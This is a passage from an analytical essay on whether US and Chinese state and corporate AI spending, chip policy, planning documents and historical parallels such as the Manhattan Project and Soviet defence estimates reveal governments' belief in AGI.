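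The refusal also did less harm than it seems, because Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips in other countries, mostly in South-East Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that these rented chips could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. Beijing could therefore protect Huawei's sales at home while Chinese companies trained models abroad.

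Beijing later reportedly relaxed its position on Nvidia chips. In September 2026, according to Reuters' *China signals approval for ByteDance, Alibaba to buy Nvidia chips*, the industry ministry asked companies for their plans to buy Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 and told some that it intended to approve them. Reuters was relaying a report by The Information that it could not verify. That report, Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, said that Chinese AI firms were struggling to find enough computing power. If the report is right, officials put self-reliance ahead of speed in 2025 but gave way when the shortage became too harmful. But the chip is meant for professional desktop computers, so they may have thought it was no threat to Huawei's best processors.

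The United States agreed to the sale of H200 chips to China, and China limited their import. Neither government acted as though a few months' lead in computing would be decisive.

### Why low spending is weak evidence of disbelief

Chinese companies spend several times less than American ones, and much of the gap comes from limits on what they can buy and earn. The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and others had ordered about 6 million RTX PRO 5500 chips, worth around $70 billion, but expected to receive only tens of thousands within four months. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so true demand is probably lower than the orders suggest, but it is still far above supply.

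In November 2026 Washington restricted Chinese firms' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in other countries, which made the shortage worse. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Nvidia has also stopped shipping the H200, according to the same report. In early December Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers (The Straits Times, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). Those suppliers cannot make enough chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has struggled to expand.

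Three of Reuters' sources expected AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. But two weeks earlier, Tencent's managers had said on an earnings call that they expected cash payments for equipment to stay near their peak through 2027 (Zheng, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*). If the Reuters source turns out to be right, a foreign analyst might mistake the drop in spending for a loss of faith in AI, when the cause would be a US rule.

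Low profits also limit Chinese companies' AI investment. Cloud computing in China has thin margins because a dozen or so companies, some of them state-owned, compete on price. Reuters reported that Alibaba had cut the price of one of its models by 97%. ByteDance charged as little as $0.35 for a million tokens, the small units of text that models process, against an average of $5.63 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Analysts expected Alibaba's cloud business to make an operating profit of 9.2% of sales in 2027, less than a quarter of the margin at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. At those margins, Alibaba would earn about $0.9 billion on $10 billion of extra sales and AWS more than $3.7 billion, so Amazon can justify investing far more for the same increase in sales.

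Chinese businesses have also been slow to move to the cloud. In DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China cites figures from a state-backed think tank that put cloud use at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. As a share of revenue, Alibaba's capital spending is not far behind that of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. The investment research firm Morningstar expected Alibaba's to average about 15% over three years, while the three American companies were averaging 21% in 2025.

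Some Chinese commentators reject these excuses. The article that Ding translated says that companies use export controls to excuse their lack of ambition, and that in 2024 Tencent spent 168.1 billion yuan on share buybacks, dividends and debt repayments, more than double its capital spending. Ding warns that the author gives no sources for several claims. The point about buybacks is still fair, because Tencent had money that it chose not to invest. ChinaTalk's sceptic argues that anyone convinced that AGI was imminent would have concentrated China's AI chips in large clusters. China added more than a million chips in 2024, enough for several very large ones, but they went to many small sites that often stood half idle.

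Events in 2026 weaken this argument, at least for the companies. Reuters' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026) gives Tencent's capital spending as 84.7 billion yuan in the first half of the year and 81.4 billion in the third quarter, more than six times the figure for the same quarter a year earlier. In those nine months Tencent invested about as much as it paid shareholders and lenders in all of 2024. Its free cash flow in the third quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan because it prepaid suppliers for computing, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). Without those prepayments it would have been plus 16.9 billion.

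Tencent's AI agent WorkBuddy had gained more than 10 million daily users, who used over 100 trillion tokens a day. Nothing suggests that Beijing's view of AGI changed as sharply in the same year. The sixfold increase makes the rough total of $100 billion a year for Chinese companies look too low, but does not make it better evidence of what the government believes.

The remaining gap is weak evidence of what Beijing believes, because with chips scarce and margins thin, companies would probably spend little either way. Reasonable probabilities of spending this low are 0.9 if Beijing believes in AGI and 0.95 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and a 30% estimate of belief falls only to 29%. If chips were plentiful and cloud services profitable, the probabilities might instead be 0.3 and 0.8, and the same low spending would cut the estimate to about 14%.

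### The dispute over Beijing's aims

Company budgets are such weak evidence of what Beijing believes that the argument has mostly been about documents. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) makes the fullest case that the leadership wants AGI. It starts from the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which included models and theory of "general artificial intelligence" in its research aims. In 2023 the Beijing city government published measures to explore new paths to AGI. Anhui province offered subsidies to winners of a general AI competition, and Shanghai launched an AGI programme in April 2025. That month Xi told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI. In August the State Council's "AI+" policy set goals for spreading AI through the economy by 2027, 2030 and 2035.

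Jamestown's best argument is that Beijing can pursue both AI applications and AI research. Selling AI to factories and hospitals pays for research and maintains public support, while research keeps China from depending on American models. On this view, plans that focus on factories and hospitals are not evidence that Beijing lacks interest in AGI.

The evidence that Beijing is interested in AGI is weaker. Jamestown concedes that Xi's main speech on AI, in 2018, did not use the term. The passages it quotes from the AI+ policy are about software agents, scientific models and companies built around AI, which it calls "AGI-adjacent". It also cites Eddie Wu's remark that AGI is a certainty as a sign that the Party-state considers AGI attainable, but this infers the government's view from a company executive's speech.

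Beijing's statements are hard to interpret partly because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or merely AI that does many kinds of task. The Politburo used it in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. ChinaTalk's sceptic points to an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily some weeks later that defined the term as the opposite of specialised AI and said that the technology was at an early stage. When the industry ministry made "AGI" a funding priority, it listed AGI beside the metaverse and asked for data centres with just 1,024 processors, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

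ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had won the debate, based on the evidence of early 2025. Later that year, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and the researcher Kristy Loke made a similar argument in The Wire China. They wrote that most influential policy advisers in China saw today's AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan Project. They do not name these advisers, so readers have to trust their account. Brookings looks at what Chinese companies do and finds them competing on cheaper models, wider use, and AI in cars, phones and robots, partly because Beijing steers them that way and partly because they lack chips.

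Others disagree. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* calls AGI a shared goal of Chinese companies, institutes and the national government. In September 2026, after the release of the strong Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, another article in The Wire China called it a misconception that Beijing's emphasis on deployment shows it is "not AGI-pilled".

Much of this dispute disappears if we separate whether Beijing wants AGI from when it expects AGI. Jamestown and CSET argue that Beijing wants AGI. The sceptics mostly argue that it does not expect AGI soon and has not organised the country around it. Nearly all the evidence on both sides is consistent with a government that wants AGI eventually and meanwhile funds research institutes, provincial programmes and a great many factory robots. Such a government resembles government C in the calculation about the $100 billion cluster, which believes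 the stakes are high but AGI is far off.

### AGI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The five-year plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 supports this reading. According to Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina, it mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan. General AI appears in only one clause, which encourages people to "explore" paths towards it. The government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for the year, does not mention general AI. Johanna Costigan, also writing in DigiChina, infers that officials regard it as a longer-term goal, worth mentioning in the five-year plan but not urgent enough for the annual report.

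Costigan translates the term as "general-purpose AI". Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, reads it as AGI, because the same passage of the plan separately promotes "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型), and the drafters would probably not have needed both terms if they meant the same thing. This is a good argument, though plans like this are written by committees, which may not choose every word carefully. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", partly because the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI.

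Her larger point undermines the use of data centres as a proxy for belief in AGI. Leading American laboratories expect AGI to come from software that writes better software, an approach that needs enormous computing power. Many Chinese scientists think that human-level intelligence requires a body, or at least constant feedback from the physical world. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University describes three stages, in which models interact with people, then agents interact with virtual worlds, then robots interact with the real one. Zheng Nanning, a professor with a similar view, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session that Jamestown cites.

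A government persuaded by these scientists would spend on robots, sensors and factories where the robots can practise, and an observer counting processors would miss most of that spending. But an observer counting robots could overestimate the scientists' influence, because China's workforce is shrinking and Qian thinks this is probably why the state supports robotics. She also suspects that the chip shortage influenced the scientists' theory, since the theory makes computing power less important.

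Chinese officials have avoided committing themselves in public. When the American account of Xi's state visit in September 2026 used "super intelligence" for AI, China's foreign ministry said it respected the choice and that AI was still developing, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). In Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said the government treats AI as something like electricity or the car, not as a "god-in-a-box". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, went further before the plan was final, writing that the Party sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Her claim is about the stakes and doesn't cover when AGI might arrive.

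The strongest recent sign of change came on 16 November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. According to the post, some readers take the article as the journal's own view, and the article does not call for a slowdown. It is still better evidence of what the leadership is prepared to consider than any company's budget, because *Qiushi*'s editors answer to the Party and are not trying to sell chips.

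### Executives who do talk about AGI

Eddie Wu and Liang Wenfeng sound more like the heads of American laboratories. In February 2025 Wu said that Alibaba's ultimate goal was AGI, which he defined as AI able to do more than 80% of what people can do. He argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's GDP. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the real goal, and Alibaba's shares rose to their highest level in nearly four years. Wu may well believe all this, but Alibaba also rents out computing power, so it benefits from forecasts that everyone will soon need far more of it.

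Liang had less to gain from declaring AGI his goal. He said "Our destination is AGI" when DeepSeek had no outside investors and relied on his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. DeepSeek's budget was tiny beside Alibaba's, so using spending to judge which of the two men believed more strongly in AGI would have given the wrong answer, or at least an unreliable one.

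Other executives contradict them. Baidu's Robin Li has said that the most powerful AI is far from AGI, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thinks that China should use AI to solve practical problems and leave the philosophy to the Americans. Ren runs the company that Beijing most wants to succeed in chips. If the Party expected businesspeople to repeat an official line on AGI, they would not disagree like this in public. According to Costigan, companies are free to talk about AGI as long as they do not treat it as China's only path in AI.

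A company's silence can also be misleading. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian notes that an American laboratory would describe this as a step towards AI that improves itself, but MiniMax did not use the phrase.

Even Wu's budget is a poor guide to what he believes about AGI. On 19 November 2026 he told investors that Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres and its capital spending. Washington had tightened its chip rules that week, and nothing suggests that he had changed his mind about AGI.

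## Are state budgets a better guide?

A government decides its own budget, so public spending is more direct evidence of official belief than company spending is. A budget is a policy, and a policy is at least as good evidence of a belief as the investment it causes. But this advantage can disappear if companies are already building everything a government could want. A government that expects AGI within five years may then publish the same budget as one that has never considered it.

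### When the state only fills the gap

Substitution means that a government spends less because companies already supply what it wants. A toy model shows when this hides a belief. Suppose a government has a target for its country's total investment in frontier compute, $300 billion a year if it does not expect AGI and $700 billion if it does. It pays only for the part of the target that companies leave unbuilt. A shortage of chips may also limit what anyone in the country can usefully spend. The state's budget is then

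*G* = max(0, min(*T*, *K*) − *S*),

where *T* is the target, *K* is the most that the chip supply allows and *S* is what companies spend. The targets and the chip limits are invented.

| Case | Company spending | Chip limit | State pays if it does not expect AGI | State pays if it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich companies | $730 billion | none | $0 | $0 |
| Scarce chips | $118 billion | $150 billion | $32 billion | $32 billion |
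| Same companies, plentiful chips | $118 billion | none | $182 billion | $582 billion |
| Rich companies after a slump | $365 billion | none | $0 | $335 billion |
| Chip shortage eases | $118 billion | $400 billion | $182 billion | $282 billion |

The first row resembles the United States, where four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion this year. Both governments in the model pay nothing, so the lack of a large American programme is no evidence either way. In the earlier example, the absence of a state programme lowered the estimate of belief from 30% to 26%, but the estimate should stay at 30% if Washington behaves like the governments in this model.

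The second row resembles China, where companies spend much less and cannot get the chips they order. The state pays $32 billion whatever it believes about AGI, because the chip supply determines the figure. A foreign analyst would therefore be wrong to call the figure small and conclude that Beijing doubts AGI, or to conclude from its one-fifth share of the national total that Beijing is committed.

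Without the chip limit, the same country's budget would be $182 billion under one government and $582 billion under the other, so an observer could easily tell them apart. In general, the two budgets differ only if companies spend less than $700 billion and the chip limit is above both $300 billion and company spending. American budgets would therefore become worth studying if company spending slumped, and Chinese budgets would if domestic factories or looser export controls eased the chip shortage.

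### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a government cares only about how much computing its country has. A government may also want some computing under its own control, for work that it will not run on a company's machines. Suppose a government that expects AGI wants at least $60 billion a year of its own computing, while one that does not expect it wants $5 billion for ordinary military work. The government would then spend $60 billion or $5 billion even in the country with rich companies, whatever those companies spent. A government's spending on its own computers is therefore better evidence of whether it expects AGI than its spending on AI in general.

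A government can also get control without buying anything, by passing laws that let it requisition data centres or order suppliers to serve it first. These powers barely appear in a budget until the government uses them.

Company spending is also fixed in the model, but companies might build less if they knew that the state would fill the gap. If they cut half a dollar for every dollar of state money, the state in the third row would pay for everything, either $300 billion or $700 billion. Its budget would overstate how much computing it had added, but would still differ between the two beliefs.

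The limit on China's chip supply is not fixed either, because the state can pay to raise it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in November that China still had critical constraints in logic chips, memory chips and the machines that make them. It attributed the large gap in computing power mainly to American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). A Chinese government that wanted far more computing would put its money into chip factories before data centres, as it already does through the Big Fund. But chip factories take years to pay off, and a government that only wanted to stop depending on American suppliers would build them too.

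In the United States, the president proposes a budget and Congress decides it, so a budget can reflect the beliefs of both. The Pentagon's request for AI data centres shows what the administration wanted, while the lack of money so far shows more about Congress. The Pentagon also gave up nothing by making the request, because it asked for extra money through a reconciliation bill that Congress might never pass. If it had put the data centres in its ordinary budget, it would have had to cut ships or aircraft to make room. Defence Blog notes that the budget document doesn't divide the $4.2 billion line for sovereign AI infrastructure into smaller programmes or name the agency that would spend it, which suggests that planning had not gone far.

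### What committed states have spent before

The two usual examples of an all-out state technology programme are the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Apollo, which landed Americans on the Moon. Annual spending on each peaked at 0.4% of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion over five fiscal years and Apollo about $98 billion over fourteen.

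American GDP is now about $32 trillion, so 0.4% would be about $128 billion a year. China's is about 145 trillion yuan, and 0.4% of that would be 580 billion yuan, or $83 billion.

| Programme | Spending in a year | Share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | not comparable in today's dollars | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year (1966) | $3.0 billion at the time | 0.4% |
| US energy research, peak year (1980) | not comparable in today's dollars | 0.1% |
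| Federal AI contracts, 2023–26 average | $2.9 billion obligated | 0.01% |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure request | $46 billion, if spent in one year | 0.14% |
| China's draft data-centre plan, yearly average | 400 billion yuan | 0.3% |
| Four American companies, 2026 plans | $730 billion | 2.3% |

The US government's actual spending on AI is about a fortieth of a Manhattan-sized effort. The Pentagon's request would be about a third of one, even if the military spent it all in a year. The Chinese draft plan comes closest. If Beijing adopted it and all the money were new, spending would run at about 70% of the American programmes' peak rate for five years. Both conditions are doubtful, and the telecom operators would sell much of the capacity, whereas the atomic bomb had no commercial customers.

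The four companies are spending a share of GDP nearly six times Apollo's at its peak. The American government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, so no company was going to build either one on its own. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with energy research, whose results had to appeal to private buyers. AI resembles energy research in this respect, so there is much more room for company spending to replace government spending than there was in 1942.

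The size of a programme is also an imperfect guide to why a state wants it. Between 1975 and 1980, American spending on energy research averaged about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's average. High oil prices prompted the energy research, while Apollo was mostly a contest for prestige with the Soviet Union. Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending in 1966, and a foreign analyst looking at that share might have concluded that Washington thought the Moon would decide the Cold War.

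The Manhattan Project did not show confidence of success either. Roosevelt approved it because he feared Germany would build a bomb first, and its managers were so unsure which fuel would work that they produced both uranium and plutonium. In terms of the earlier calculation, *V* was enormous and *p* was very uncertain. A programme of that size for AGI would be strong evidence that a government thought the stakes were high, but weaker evidence that it expected success soon.

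Budgets also lag behind decisions. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project ended up costing $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much. The Congressional Research Service dates the peak in spending to 1946, but the shares it gives (0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal outlays) imply that the government was spending 40% of GDP, which fits 1945 better. Either way, spending peaked two or three years after Roosevelt gave his final approval in December 1942, around the time the public learned of the project.

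### The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official American body, asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" and better than the sharpest human minds at every task, which is much more demanding than matching people at most cognitive work.

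The Commission asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked that the defence secretary give a "DX" rating to items that AI developers need. This is the highest priority in a system that decides whose orders suppliers must fill first. A DX rating costs the Treasury very little but makes other customers wait. If the Pentagon gave one to AI chips, suppliers might have to fill the government's orders before Amazon's and Microsoft's. That would be better evidence of what the government believes about AGI than a modest budget line.

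The Commission didn't name a sum, so its comparison with the Manhattan Project can't be checked against the 0.4% of GDP. It also wanted the money to go to companies that were already investing, so public contracts might have paid for data centres that those companies would have built anyway.

The Commission's own findings gave little evidence of a race. Its technology findings describe Chinese AI for economic growth, drones and military decision-making, but report no Chinese AGI programme. The Commission judged that China was having "mixed success" across the field. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke make the same objection to American advocates of an AGI Manhattan Project, and say that the supposed race is between American companies.

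Two years later, Congress has neither created nor funded the programme. The Genesis Mission comes closest in language, since Trump's order compared its urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's, but it aims to speed up scientific research. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, described Congress and the president in October as "far from consensus" on what the government should do about AI. She wants a new commission to find a consensus, modelled on the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September.

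None of the ten chapter titles in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) mentions AGI. The AI chapter is about China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI technology, from silicon wafers to finished models. Chapter titles are weak evidence of what the twelve commissioners think, but the advisory body would probably have given AGI a chapter if it still considered it the most urgent matter before Congress.

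The 2024 proposal shows that a group of well-informed people appointed by congressional leaders took AGI seriously enough to put it first among their recommendations. It is weaker evidence of what Washington as a whole believes, because the Commission only advises and its recommendation committed no money. Congress did not act on the proposal, which is slight evidence that it did not share the commissioners' view. But companies were about to spend $410 billion in 2025, so members could easily have agreed about AGI and seen no need for public money.

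### Secret budgets

The Manhattan Project was also secret, even from most of the Congress that funded it. Leslie Groves, the general who ran it, wrote that the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank cheque. If a government could hide the Manhattan Project, perhaps it could hide a similar project to build AGI.

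The United States would find it harder to hide a Manhattan Project now. In 1944 the project took about 1% of a huge wartime budget. Today Washington publishes the total budget for its civilian and military intelligence programmes each year, without the details. In 2024 it was about $106 billion, which a programme costing $128 billion would exceed. Such a programme would also need chips from a few suppliers with public accounts and, at Stargate's rate of about $50 billion per gigawatt, as much power as the homes in two or three large cities. A secret programme of $5 billion or $10 billion is quite possible, but it would be too small to show whether the government expected AGI or wanted better code-breaking.

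China could hide more spending. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China spent 40–90% more on its military than it announced, or $330–450 billion in all. The $120 billion gap between the low and high estimates is more than a programme the size of the Manhattan Project would cost. Chips are a better check than budgets, because a secret Chinese programme would have to take them from a supply too small to meet demand from Alibaba and Tencent, and the companies would notice.

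### The Soviet defence burden

Western intelligence agencies spent decades estimating the Soviet Union's secret defence budget, and the revisions they made are a reason to be cautious about such estimates. Until the mid-1970s, the CIA thought that the Soviet Union spent about 6–8% of its gross national product (GNP, a measure close to GDP) on defence. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate to about 11–13%. That July the British defence secretary, Roy Mason, told Parliament that Britain had recently revised its own figure to 11–12% (Hansard (1976)).

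Most of the revision came from better information about Soviet prices, not from a doubling of the Soviet armed forces. The CIA worked mainly by counting weapons and troops and then estimating what each cost in roubles. If it had counted 1,000 tanks, priced them at 100,000 roubles each, and then learned that the factories charged 200,000, its estimate would have risen from 100 million roubles to 200 million with no change in the number of tanks.

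It was less clear what the change meant for Soviet intentions. An American who saw defence spending as a measure of commitment could conclude that Soviet leaders were willing to sacrifice twice as much as anyone had thought, but the new number was also consistent with their arms factories being half as efficient as anyone had thought.

The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* discusses a puzzle that people often raised at the time, a possible sign that the old figures were wrong. The Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one and Soviet military programmes were at least as large, so the Soviet Union should have spent about twice the share of GNP on defence. Under the old figures, the two countries' shares seemed about the same. The revision removed most of this discrepancy.

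The estimates kept changing afterwards. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, written in the late 1970s, found that defence had taken a nearly constant share of Soviet GNP from 1967 to 1977, 11–12% or 12–13% depending on the definition. It estimated that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4–5% a year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, American agencies agreed in 1986 that the share had risen from about 12–14% in the early 1970s to 15–17% in the early 1980s, and that spending growth had begun to slow in 1974, two years earlier than they had believed.

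The newspaper quotes Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, suggesting that procurement slowed because Soviet leaders in the mid-1970s "may have viewed the external threat as manageable". People now infer beliefs about AI from spending in the same way. Gates was inferring what Soviet leaders had believed about a decade earlier, from a spending series whose turning point the CIA had just moved. He may have been right, but Soviet factories may also have failed to deliver, and a budget total would not show that.

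Estimating Chinese computing by counting machines can lead to the same error. Suppose Beijing builds a network with the computing power of $30 billion of Nvidia chips, but uses Chinese chips that cost $60 billion for the same performance. An analyst who uses Nvidia's prices would get the network's military and commercial value about right but would count only half of what Beijing spent, which is the figure that matters for judging its beliefs.

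Even a correct total for Soviet military spending would not show how Soviet leaders themselves saw the cost in terms of the other things they could have had, which the CIA treated as a separate question. If they did not know how much of the economy the military absorbed, its size revealed little about how much they valued it. China's leaders may be in a similar position with AI, since nobody publishes a sound total. If they have never seen the total, its size can't reveal what they believe.

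### Decisions that would tell more

Some decisions would be much more likely from a government that expected AGI than from one that did not, and substitution doesn't hide them in the same way.

If investors stopped funding data centres and the state replaced them, it would have to want the computing itself, or at least the jobs. The form of the rescue would help show which it wanted. A government worried about a recession would guarantee loans for every data centre, whereas one worried about AGI would keep the largest training clusters running and let the rest fail.

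Neither country has faced that choice yet. Washington refused OpenAI a backstop in November 2025, but private lenders were still willing to lend. Alphabet and Amazon are now spending more cash than they bring in, but they can borrow. China has had the worse shock. A slump in its technology shares had wiped out about $480 billion of market value in under four months by late October, according to The Korea Times, which attributes the slump to worries about AI demand and export controls. Beijing often supports falling share prices, so buying these shares would reveal little about its view of AGI. Better evidence will come in 2027. Alibaba says it may cut its capital spending, and if state-owned China Mobile raised its computing budget by the same amount, the state would be taking over the investment. Chips are scarce, though, so the same processors might just go to a different buyer.

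The Pentagon's proposed data centres are the best American candidate for state spending on computing capacity with no commercial use, since the government would own them and run secret work on them. But Defence Blog's list of likely uses includes logistics, predicting when equipment needs maintenance, intelligence analysis and targeting, all of which an army would want even without AGI. Existing contracts look no more ambitious. Denford and colleagues describe federal agencies as still experimenting with AI, and 87% of the suppliers in their data have only one or two contracts.

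China's planned state network would mostly sell computing to companies, so it isn't good evidence that the government expects AGI. Chinese military purchases could in principle be better evidence. The US-China Commission reports that the army is trying to get Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI, but ordinary uses would explain this, and the Commission's account does not suggest that the army wants the chips to train a frontier model. Stronger evidence in either country would be the purchase of a training cluster as large as the leading laboratories', closed to paying customers and far bigger than the military's present work requires.

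**Securing model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A government that expected the balance of power to depend on them would guard them like weapon designs, with security-cleared staff and criminal penalties for leaks.

The United States moved a little way towards this and then back. Biden's rule on chip exports would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but Trump withdrew it in 2025, and his AI Action Plan encouraged companies to publish weights instead. In a joint report on Chinese models in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) complained that much of China's progress came from capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing those who extract them. It also complained that America had no competitive open-weight model of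 its own, and recommended building one. The committee chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, even after a House committee warned in 2012 that it threatened American networks. Two years before the joint report, the Commission's comparison had been to the atomic bomb. The House chairmen seem to fear dependence on a supplier, which they could do without believing in AGI.

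Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. The committee calls this a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, backed by state policy and capital. If so, it is evidence that Beijing does not expect these models to be decisive soon, because a state would be unlikely to let companies give away the plans for a decisive weapon. But the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the country that is behind gains by giving away what the leader sells, and Beijing could stop the practice as soon as a Chinese model became good enough to worry about. An order to keep a strong new model's weights secret would be worth watching for, but it would cost no public money, so it would not appear in a budget.

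Hardware controls matter here too, since keeping weights secret achieves less if a rival can buy the chips to train its own model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, though none had shipped by then. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. One department thus approved advanced chips for firms that another considers part of a rival's military, and it's hard to find a single belief about AGI behind both positions. Members of both parties want the annual defence bill to permanently ban selling the best chips to China.

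**Taking control of laboratories.** A government that thought one company was about to build AGI would want a say in that company's decisions, through a board seat, a legal power to stop its work, or outright ownership.

Washington's clearest conflict with an AI laboratory came early in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its tools for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The defence secretary labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which in effect ended its federal work well beyond the Pentagon, as Denford and colleagues describe. Officials who expected Anthropic to build a decisive technology would have had a strong reason to keep working with it. But they might have expected its rivals to build one too, in which case losing Anthropic would have mattered little.

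The White House did intervene at Nvidia, whose chips most laboratories depend on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a security scandal, and the company lost about $1 trillion in market value within days. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors, who reinstated him by 23 November. This was unusual pressure on a private company, but Huang had cultivated a close relationship with Trump, and a trillion-dollar fall in the stock market would alarm any president.

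Congress may provide better evidence in 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Politico, which Lau and colleagues cite, reported that she might go ahead without her Republican co-author. A legislator who thought of AI as office software would have no reason to add those requirements. If the bill passed, it would be better evidence of what Congress believes about AGI than any sum it has appropriated so far, although auditing a laboratory involves much less government control than running one.

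Beijing has for years had more tools than Washington for controlling companies, including golden shares and Party organisations, and has used them mainly to police content and competition. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought in 2025 that China's new law protecting private companies signalled looser control. Early that year, however, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. This suggests that officials thought these people knew something worth protecting. But Chinese officials had treated other valuable industries in much the same way, so the instruction is better evidence that they consider AI important than that they believe in AGI. An order moving DeepSeek's researchers into a state laboratory would be much stronger evidence of that belief.
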